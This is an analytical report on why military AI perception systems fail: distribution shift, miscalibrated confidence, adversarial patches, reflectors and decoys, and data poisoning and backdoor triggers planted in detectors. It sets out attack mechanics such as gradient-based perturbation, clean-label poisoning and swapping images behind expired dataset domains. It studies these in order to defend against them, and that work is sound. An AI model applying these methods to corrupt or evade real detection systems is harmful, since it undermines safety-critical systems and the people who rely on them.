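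In simulation, an AI easily beat a human pilot, partly through manoeuvres that no pilot would have tried. In later tests, many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers led the test pilots to shut off the autonomy and end the test, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (2025).

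For example, Shield AI, a company that worked on the agents, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports immediate gains in precision and safety at the next tests. According to AFRL, a team could update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours.

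Two kinds of shift probably overlapped here. A real aircraft never behaves exactly like its simulation, so the agents met inputs that they had not seen in training. There was also concept shift, because a different penalty $L$ changed the right manoeuvre for the same situation. The aggressive approach might have won the fight in the air as well, but a crash in an F-16 kills the pilot instead of just losing a simulated game.

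A pilot who switches off the AI may be too cautious, so the decision doesn't prove that the manoeuvre would have failed. None of these accounts gives a disengagement rate either, so there is no X-62A percentage to compare with Maven's. The lesson from the X-62A is more about what developers choose to measure. Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) warns that tactics learned in training can improve performance and still hinder adoption if developers don't weigh them against the concerns of testers and operators.

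### How quickly cybersecurity data go stale

In cybersecurity, training data becomes outdated even if the system stays in the same place. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, examined network intrusion detection and malware identification. It found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both tasks, and that the age of the data mattered as well as its quality.

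One recommendation is to divide a dataset into segments and test how well a system trained on some of them performs on the others. Repeating this over time gives an estimate of the "data decay rate", which developers can use to estimate how long a system will last before it needs complete retraining. If only recent data are useful, developers also have less to train on, which limits how good the system can be even when it is new.

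Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) reports on a study that put six public collections of Windows programs into a common format. Detectors scored in the high 90s on data like their training data but much lower on a large collection called SOREL-20M. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) followed Android malware over time and found that accuracy declined as the gap between training and test data grew.

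The Android study also tested the detectors on programs whose recorded features the researchers had altered to escape detection. Accuracy on these programs also fell over time, and in some set-ups the attack success rate rose. Retraining on a growing store of data reduced this loss of robustness but didn't eliminate it. An ageing detector can therefore become both less accurate and easier to fool, which is a reason to consider shift and attack together.

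These datasets contain more than one kind of shift. New malware and new harmless programs change the inputs, and the share of each type of malware rises and falls. Security researchers often call all of this "concept drift", which is a broader term than "concept shift" as used here.

### Vision-language models on overhead images

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, learn from far more varied pictures than specialised recognisers do, so they might cope better with unfamiliar scenes. Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of how well they handle images taken from above.

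*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 models on 35,491 questions about civilian vehicles in ten scenes that drones photographed from several heights and angles. Some questions require a count or a distance, and others require the model to find the same car in a second picture. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for close numerical answers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, scored 59.88. The best of the 18 models designed for robots and other physical systems scored 43.29. Three models specialised in overhead imagery did worse than all 18, and the two whose scores appear in the main comparison got 4.38 and 8.31. Performance varied with the drone's height and camera tilt, and identifying the exact type of vehicle remained hard.

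The specialists' low scores are surprising because these models are designed for overhead imagery. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, since the specialist GeoChat-7B scored 8.31 and a smaller general model scored 18.81. The cause could be that the specialists are older, or that their developers tuned them on earlier collections of images and questions. Calling a system a "remote-sensing model" doesn't guarantee that it suits a particular drone's images.

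*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for military scenes from China's National University of Defense Technology and other institutions, with 10,738 overhead images from 24 countries. The team tested 52 models without training them on the task and found only moderate performance. The models were weak at complex reasoning and at locating and outlining the objects that a question described. General-purpose models often confused places with similar functions, such as airports, training grounds and launch sites. Lai and colleagues also warn that scores on some older benchmarks may be too high, because those benchmarks reuse public images that the models may have seen during training.

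Neither benchmark strictly measures a fall in performance, which would require testing the same model with the same kind of question on two sets of images, one similar to its training data and one not. Some low scores may simply reflect hard questions. The training data of commercial models are also mostly secret, so outsiders can only guess how much a picture of a missile site differs from the images used to train GPT-6 Astra. The variation in scores with height and camera angle comes closest to a measured covariate shift. The results do show that broad training has not yet solved the problem, because the strongest model still scored about 40 points below a perfect 100 on photographs of ordinary cars.

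### The vehicle detector after a shift

Most of these cases mix several changes, but we can examine each change separately with the hypothetical vehicle detector. In its original test, which had 100 tanks in 10,000 tiles, the detector's precision was 48%.

Suppose the enemy withdraws most of its armour and only 10 tiles in 10,000 contain a tank. Under this label shift, the detector still finds 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of the other tiles. It therefore raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 8%.

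Suppose the images again contain 100 tanks but come from a new sensor, which cuts the detection rate to 60% and triples the false-alarm rate to 3%. This is covariate shift. The detector finds 60 tanks and raises 297 false alarms, so precision is 60 out of 357, or about 17%. The last row of the table combines both changes.

| | Tanks present | Tanks found | False alerts | Precision | Overall accuracy |
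|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| Fewer tanks | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| New sensor | 100 | 60 | 297 | 17% | 96.6% |
| Fewer tanks and new sensor | 10 | 6 | 300 | 2% | 97.0% |

The pattern is easier to see in the number of correct alerts per false alert. With the earlier symbols, $\pi$ for the share of tiles with a tank, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, it is

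$$\frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

The withdrawal of the tanks lowers only the first factor, by about tenfold, and the new sensor lowers only the second, from 90 to 20. Since the factors multiply, the two changes together cut the ratio about 45-fold, from 0.91 correct alerts per false one to 0.02. A unit could tolerate either change alone, but both together may make the detector worthless.

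For a unit worried about missing a tank, the new sensor does much more harm than the withdrawal. With the new sensor, the detector misses 40 of every 100 tanks, and analysts can't recover them by checking alerts more patiently. After the withdrawal it still finds 90 of every 100, and the main problem for analysts is that most alerts are false. Precision alone would rank the two changes the other way, since it is 8% after the withdrawal and 17% with the new sensor. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because it rises slightly when the tanks leave.

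Maven's 30% figure for snow is ambiguous in the same way. If it is a detection rate, the software was missing most of the tanks, but if it is precision, part of the drop could have occurred because the winter images contained fewer tanks.

### Why confidence stays high

A detector usually attaches a confidence to each answer, and it would be convenient if that number fell whenever the conditions became unfamiliar. It often does fall a little, but by less than accuracy. The reason lies in how the system calculates it. For a detector with two possible answers, the network adds up the evidence in a tile into a single score $z$, and a standard formula turns the score into a confidence:

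$$p(\text{tank}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2.2 gives 90%. Training pushes $z$ up for tiles with a tank and down for the others. The formula doesn't measure whether the tile resembles the training data.

If a new sensor produces images with stronger contrast, and this doubles a tile's score from 2.2 to 4.4, the confidence rises from 90% to almost 99%, although the image contains no new evidence of a tank. The same thing can happen in real networks, which are more complex. A snow-covered barn with sharp, bright edges may get a high score because sharp edges were associated with tanks in the desert.

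Systems that choose among several classes usually assign probabilities that add up to 100% across the classes they know, even when an object belongs to none of them. If an unfamiliar launcher looks slightly more like a tank than like a truck or any other known class, the system may give "tank" a probability of nearly 100%.

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. But calibration, like a test score, holds only for a particular distribution. If a detector that was well calibrated on the original test reports 90% confidence that a tile contains a tank, the odds under those test conditions are nine to one. When tanks become ten times rarer, the odds fall about tenfold, to roughly 0.9 to one, which is a probability of 47%. The detector still reports 90% because the image is the same.

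In that example, anyone who knew the new share of tanks could correct the number by hand. That correction doesn't work under covariate shift, because the detector's errors have changed in unknown ways. The Air Force recogniser reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time, and an operator watching only its confidence would have seen no sign of trouble. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

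The problem also affects smaller models and data other than images. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) tested three fairly simple classifiers for network intrusions, first on traffic like their training data and then under a shift. Alalawi observes that operators often read such a system's scores as probabilities without checking that they are. Recalibration can repair the scores, but it needs labelled examples from the new setting, which may not exist in the first days of an operation.

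## Deceiving a deployed system through its sensors

Snow and new cameras lower a detector's accuracy by accident. In an evasion attack, an enemy searches for the change to the image that lowers accuracy most, and that change can be far smaller than the one snow causes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known 2013 demonstration in which a model correctly recognised a photograph of a school bus, but labelled the bus an ostrich after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice.

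### Why a small change can flip an answer

During training, the optimisation procedure works out how the penalty $L$ would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters to reduce it. (Training uses a smooth version of the penalty, because a plain 1 for wrong and 0 for right has no slope to follow.) An attacker can do the same calculation for the input and find how the penalty would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These slopes, one per pixel, form the gradient. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ is a small change to that pixel, then

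$$L(f(x+\delta),y) \;\approx\; L(f(x),y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

If no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the penalty rises most when every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the penalty. The total rise is then about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but the total can be large because there are thousands of terms and they all have the same sign.

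For example, suppose the vehicle detector gives a score of 2.2 to a greyscale tile of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. That score means 90% confidence in a tank, by the formula in the previous section. Suppose also that moving any one pixel by one level changes the score by 0.0005. If every pixel moves one level in the direction that lowers the score, the 10,000 effects add up to 5. The score falls to −2.8 and the confidence to about 6%, although the picture looks the same. If each pixel instead moves one level up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The score typically changes by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0005 = 0.05$, and the confidence stays close to 90%.

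A detector can work well in ordinary sensor noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed an explanation in 2014. It assumes that the network's output changes almost linearly near the original image, which is only roughly true of real networks but close enough for attacks to work.

Someone standing next to a tank can't adjust every pixel in a drone's image by one level, so the usual physical substitute is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that changes a small part of the image a great deal. The pattern has to work despite the printer's limited colours, glare, awkward angles and, above all, distance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses a set-up in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so a decal 2 metres wide fills roughly 36 by 36 pixels, or about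 1,300 in all. From twice as far away it fills about 320. That leaves fewer pixels whose effects can add up, and the camera blurs away the pattern's fine detail.

### What the attacker has to know

Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. Researchers call an attack with this full knowledge a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model but can train a substitute and calculate an attack on that. The attack often works on the real target too, because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar features. Other black-box methods send the target many inputs and study its outputs, but an enemy army will seldom be able to do this with a fielded targeting system. Most real enemies would have partial knowledge, such as which public dataset a contractor started from.

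In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked a small network that sorted tiny colour images into ten classes, such as ships and trucks, with 73% accuracy. The attacker could alter every pixel.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
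|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and network design | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew nothing brought the model's accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The attacker with full knowledge lowered it by only 10 more points.

The result for the ignorant attacker probably overstates the danger to the defender. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images in this dataset are so alike that the substitute model may have closely resembled the target. An enemy photographing its own vehicles with its own cameras would get a less similar model. The team imitated this by blurring the substitute's training images, but the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

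They also tried two defences. The first split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. Each model had learned from less data, and its accuracy under a no-knowledge attack was only 10–12%. The second scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

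### Printed patterns over the desert

The RAND team then tested the attack outdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 drone videos, mostly filmed from 400 feet, of a Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property in California. Some showed printed patches on the Jeep or along its route. The team had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the detectors.

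When the team pasted the patterns into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors that Zhang and colleagues report on. The printed patterns had much less effect. With the camera at an altitude of about 100 feet, they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which is a little stronger than the low-altitude results support.

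The detectors were also working outside their training conditions. One, trained on satellite images, often labelled the Jeep a building, with or without a patch. This mismatch is realistic because fielded systems face it too, but it makes it harder to tell how many errors the patterns caused. Hartnett and colleagues also caution that they tried only a few of the many possible settings and judged some results by eye.

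Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from aircraft at realistic distances would take patterns at least as large as football fields, which rules out hiding moving vehicles this way. They also argue that video favours the defender. Even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

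The second estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. At the same 99% rate, a vehicle could go undetected for minutes and then be detected for several seconds.

### Radar reflectors and altered voices

Printed patterns do not affect radar, so Zhang and colleagues studied corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. The team simulated the echo of a reflector one foot wide and added it to vehicles in radar scenes assembled from the MSTAR images. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which combines how many objects it finds, how accurately it locates and identifies them, and how few false alarms it raises.

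The reflectors cut the detector's score from 57% to 32%, but reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with a reflector in the middle of each vehicle, the detector scored 56% on such images.

This is good evidence that retraining works against a trick the defender has noticed. But the simulated enemy did not respond by moving the reflectors or using bigger ones, and nobody tested a real reflector with a real radar. Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors could hide a scene completely, though an analyst could also tell from the bright spots that something man-made was there. An enemy with the right transmitter would have little reason to settle for a trick that fools only software, because it could insert false objects into the radar image that would fool people too.

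The study's clearest comparison between sophisticated and crude methods comes from intercepted speech. A system that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time. An adversarial attack, which adds static that listeners can't hear, lowered this to 70%. Ordinary static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the adversarial method was designed to corrupt transcripts, not to disguise speakers. The adversarial method also failed when the team played the sound through the air. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a newer attack that needed no inside knowledge and worked over the air 70–100% of the time in laboratory tests, and they think adversarial attacks on speech systems may be approaching practical use.

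### Does the case for ordinary concealment still hold?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than the academic literature implies, and that older methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Hartnett and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. That person could print an adversarial sticker, but could also cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it over.

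The objection that people would notice a plastic sheet but not the sticker matters less if software screens the images and people see only its alerts, as in RAND's scenario. Analysts then never see a tank that the software misses, however odd it looks, so a plastic sheet works as well as a subtle pattern.

Two studies from 2026 support RAND's view in part. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) digitally pasted patches into overhead images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 56% to between 6% and 11%, depending on whether the patches were on the car's roof or beside it. But unoptimised patches with random patterns also lowered it to between 20% and 40%. For roof patches, the random pattern accounted for 36 points of the 50-point fall, so much of the effect came from simply covering part of the car.

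Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal from different heights in simulation. Against one model, which labels every pixel in an image, it succeeded in 69% of cases from 19–30 metres, 18% from 30–40 metres and under 4% from 50–63 metres. The steep drop at about 30 metres (100 feet) is close to where RAND's patterns stopped working. Against ordinary object detectors, the decal barely outperformed an unoptimised decal of the same size at any height, with a success rate at most 2.6 percentage points higher.

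They then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of pictures. An attack with success rate $p$ would fail 21 times in a row with probability $(1-p)^{21}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.133$. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 13% at the 95% confidence level, but an attack that worked 12.1% of the time, as the simulation predicted, would still fail all 21 times in about 7% of such tests. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent trials would be.

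Other results are harder to reconcile with RAND's. Woo and Lee present measurements, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, of real cars with printed patches seen from about 40 and 60 metres, well beyond RAND's 100 feet (about 30 metres). The patches reduced the detector's average score for the car to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. A lower score doesn't always mean a missed car, though. If a detector normally gives a car 0.9, a drop to 75% of that leaves a score of 0.68, and the detector would still find the car.

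Covering the whole vehicle may also work better than a patch. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers projected photographs onto a whiteboard and placed an 18-centimetre camouflaged model car in the scene. The detector missed the car every time. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which presents another camouflage method, also used model cars for its physical tests, at 1:24 scale. A model on a table can reproduce the viewing angle and the number of pixels, but not dust, haze or a shaking camera. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents camouflage clothing against drones, criticises most earlier work for focusing on flat images and neglecting such complications. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that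 look more like standard military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anyone in the field.

One of Shrestha and colleagues' digital tests helps explain why the findings vary so much. They compared a decal designed for every vehicle, height and angle with decals each tailored to a single picture. On the same 24 pictures, the general decal succeeded in 42% of cases and the tailored ones in 100%. Nobody could use the tailored decals in practice, because an attacker would have to know exactly what picture the drone was about to take. So an attacker needs to know or control the viewing conditions as well as know the model.

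RAND's conclusion therefore still looks right for high-altitude surveillance, where the enemy controls neither the angle nor the distance. It is less secure for small drones that fly low. The "target lock" drones in Ukraine fly straight at their targets, so they come within the range where patterns have worked. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in a second and a half, so it may hit the target even if the software loses it.

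RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, published in September 2026, finds that adversarial attacks may shift the balance between attack and defence in favour of the attacker. This appears to contradict the 2022 study, but both can be right because their scope differs. The 2022 study tested whether someone could hide an object from a sensor, while the newer report uses five scenarios to examine disruption in general, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Attackers may also have easier routes than deceiving a sensor. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who has already broken into a computer network can often manipulate an AI system more practically by ordinary hacking than by gradient-based methods.

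### Decoys, tyres and somersaults

An attacker can often deceive a system without knowing anything about its model. The oldest method is the decoy, which is meant to cause a false alert rather than a missed target. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden replicas of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in Ukraine. A decoy that good fools people as well as software, and a detector that marks it as a target is working as trained.

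Suppose 100 of the vehicle detector's 10,000 tiles contain tanks and another 100 contain convincing inflatable ones. The detector flags 90 of each and raises 98 false alarms on the remaining 9,800 tiles. Its precision falls from 48% to 32%, because only 90 of its 278 alerts are now real tanks. Analysts have nearly 50% more alerts to check, and the extra ones are the hardest to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues left decoys out of their tests, but they point out that the defender gains a labelled training example once it recognises a decoy.

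Satellite photographs from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft covered with tyres, but gave no figures. Some observers had suggested other purposes, such as protection against drones. If Moore is right, the tyres are a deliberate covariate shift, since the object is still a bomber but its outline no longer matches the training images. The method requires no gradient calculations, and old tyres cost almost nothing. Retraining on images of bombers with tyres would probably solve the problem, as it did with the reflectors, until the Russians changed the disguise.

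Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days improving a system for detecting people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept along under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, but its training had not included anyone somersaulting.

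The story is a DARPA official's recollection of a single day, so it can't establish an error rate for today's systems. Models trained on far more varied images might well recognise a somersaulting Marine. The box is a harder problem because it may hide the person completely. A moving box would make a human guard suspicious, but a detector trained only to find people isn't trained to report it. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs might help.

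Armed forces also see deception as an opportunity. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in operations that exploit deception.

### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues' main technical recommendation is sensor fusion, which combines information from several sensors. A printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't change an object's radar echo or stop its radio transmissions. Running the same image through detectors at several scales also helps, because a pattern designed for one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

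The benefit depends on how the system combines the answers. Suppose that a camera, a radar and a radio receiver detect an exposed tank 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and that each raises a false alarm 1% of the time. A pattern cuts the camera's detection rate to 5%. Separately, a decoy fools the camera 90% of the time but looks like empty ground to the other two sensors. If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance of an alert is:

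| Rule for raising an alert | Exposed tank | Tank with the pattern | Decoy that fools only the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99% | 89% | 90% |
| At least two of three | 83% | 44% | 2% |

If a detection by any one sensor is enough to raise an alert, the pattern is nearly useless, but the decoy triggers an alert. Requiring detections from two sensors stops the decoy, but the pattern then cuts the detection rate almost in half. The designers have to decide which deception worries them more, and an enemy who learns the rule can use the other. The any-sensor rule also triples the ordinary false-alarm rate to about 3%, which is a serious problem when most tiles are empty.

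Different sensors' errors are often not independent. Fog that obscures a camera's view may also weaken a laser scanner, and a tank in a hangar is hidden from both. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and a laser scanner killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Two of the three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

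The car's software made matters worse. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, it changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fusion system should keep a continuous record of each object, even while the object's classification is uncertain. That would also help against a patch that works only from some angles, since the system would still have a record of the vehicle from a moment earlier.

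RAND based its argument for fusion on this case and on general principles, and did not test fusion against an attack on several sensors at once. It is right that a paper patch would not fool radar, but it is unclear whether an enemy could cheaply combine a patch with a reflector and radio silence. An army that already practises camouflage and radio discipline would have some of the skills needed.

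### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. When it announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), it cited an experiment in which alterations to a stop sign made a model classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (DARPA, 2019). Each existing defence mostly worked against one particular attack, so an enemy could get round it by choosing another. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme sought a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and more realistic ways to test defences.

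GARD's best-documented results are tools for researchers. A test bed called Armory lets them run defences against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the results hold up (DARPA, 2021). Armory relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and also covers data poisoning. GARD also produced the APRICOT dataset, which helps researchers study how well physical patches work against object detectors in real scenes.

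DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA's summary of the programme doesn't include a figure for how much any defence improved a military system, so it is hard to say how far GARD got towards its main goal.

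The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* page gives a reason much like RAND's complaint about the academic literature: researchers usually test attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, no one has demonstrated them in operational ones, and the risks to battlefield systems therefore "remain largely unknown".

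SABER's red team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with repeated exercises in battlefield-like settings. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, said researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different methods to do real harm.

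The exercises described in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) could fill two gaps in the RAND study. The red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, so the exercises could show how much an enemy's knowledge matters when the target is real equipment rather than small images of trucks and ships. The red team must also consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras, so SABER could test sensor fusion, which RAND did not.

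DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER yet. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for the programme.

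## Corrupting the data a target-recognition system learns from

An attacker who uses a printed pattern to fool a finished detector has to make it work from whatever height and angle the enemy's drone flies at. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead pick a convenient sign, such as a painted cross, and teach the detector to react to it. The hard part is then getting altered examples into the data before training, usually without knowing how the defender will train the system.

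### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Battista Biggio and two colleagues gave poisoning its usual mathematical form in 2012, as Dahme notes in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026). It is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The defender solves the inner problem by training on whatever data arrive. The attacker solves the outer one by choosing changes to the data, and gets a score that depends on how the trained system behaves:

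$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{A}} \; G(\theta_P), \qquad \text{where} \quad \theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \,\cup\, P} L(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Here $D$ is the data the attacker leaves unchanged, and $P$ is the altered or added examples. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as relabeling at most 1% of the images. $\theta_P$ is the set of parameters produced by training on $D$ and $P$ together, and $G$ is the attacker's score.

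The attacker does not set the parameters directly, and can only test how well a particular $P$ works by training a model on it. Finding the best $P$ exactly would require doing this for every possible $P$, with the defender's own model and data. Attacks on image detectors therefore tend to use a fixed recipe, such as pasting the same patch into many images and changing their labels.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, sorts attacks by their goal, which amounts to sorting them by $G$. In general degradation, $G$ is the average error on ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack, $G$ counts only errors on chosen cases, such as one new model of tank. In a backdoor attack, $G$ rises with errors on inputs that carry the trigger and falls with any loss of ordinary performance. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep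 Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists both causing errors on triggered inputs and preserving ordinary performance as requirements, since a backdoor that degrades ordinary performance is likely to be noticed.

An ordinary test will reveal general degradation, but targeted errors may barely affect overall accuracy. If the new tank model appears in 5 of 10,000 test tiles, a detector that misses it every time loses at most 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy. The test can also miss a backdoor, since the test set normally lacks the trigger.

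The vehicle detector illustrates why a backdoor needn't harm ordinary performance. Suppose a tank's shape gives a tile a score of 2.2, which means 90% confidence that the tile contains a tank. The attacker adds tiles of tanks with a white cross on the roof, labelled "no tank". Training can fit these labels by giving the cross a weight of −4.4, which lowers the score to −2.2 and the confidence to 10%. None of the other tiles contains a white cross, so this weight doesn't change their scores.

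But if the network doesn't learn to recognize the cross, perhaps because it is too small, the poisoned tiles are tanks with wrong labels. These contradict the correctly labeled examples, so the network becomes worse at detecting tanks, with or without the cross.

### False labels and correct labels

In false-label poisoning, which researchers usually call "dirty-label", the label contradicts the image. Hershkovitz gives the example of a drone-image system that under-reports threats because enemy vehicles were labelled as civilian trucks in its training data. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this kind of attack assumes access to the labelling process, and a person who inspects the samples is likely to notice the false labels.

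"Clean-label" poisoning alters training images but keeps labels that a human would agree with. Suppose the attacker wants the system to call any vehicle with a white cross a truck. One method is to distort real pictures of trucks slightly, so that the network has more trouble recognising them, and then add the cross. Because the usual signs of a truck are unreliable in these pictures, the network learns to rely more on the cross. A white cross on a tank then makes the network more likely to classify the tank as a truck.

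Correct labels help disguise an attack, but *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that correct-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often. In an early example using handwritten digits, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), the effect fell quickly once the attacker altered less than 20% of the chosen digit's images, whereas false-label attacks had worked with 1–4% of samples. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest because, with ten digits, 20% of one digit's images is only about 2% of the whole dataset.

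Attackers can poison radio data as well as photographs. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) simulated a backdoor in a system that identifies types of radio signal. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time.

### Routes into the training data

What an attacker can do depends heavily on where the attacker gets in.

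| Route | What the attacker can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Images and labels | The developer may inspect the data or not use them |
| Pretrained models | The data and the whole training process | The developer trains the model further on other data |
| Labelling contractors | Labels | Several people may label each image |
| Insiders | Images, labels or software | Recruitment and the risk of exposure |
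| Objects placed where the enemy will photograph them | What the images show | The enemy writes the labels |

Many large public datasets come as lists of web links, and developers download the images themselves. Hershkovitz describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain that appears in such a list and put different images at the old addresses. The list doesn't change, so it looks as trustworthy as before.

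Tampering with a whole public dataset can also corrupt the test images, so a model trained on the tampered data may still score well. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) altered the MSTAR radar images so that the background revealed the vehicle type. In two such experiments, the model scored 99.3% and 99.86% on test images with the same tampering, but 92.68% and 82.18% on clean images.

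Pretrained models give an attacker the most control, because the supplier can alter the training procedure as well as the data, and the customer may never see either. Attackers can also upload a model under a name that closely resembles a trusted model's. Fine-tuning pretrained models is common among the Ukrainian developers Vasankari met, so a compromised model could reach systems at the front.

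A labelling contractor can usually change only the labels. Dishonest workers are hard to tell from careless ones. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. If three randomly chosen workers label each image, an enemy who controls 10% of the workers will have a majority on only 2.8% of the images ($3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$). This check is useless if the enemy controls the contractor's database.

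Insiders can add a few carefully chosen examples directly to the training set. They may also know which model the developers use and what they test for, which makes the outer problem much easier to solve.

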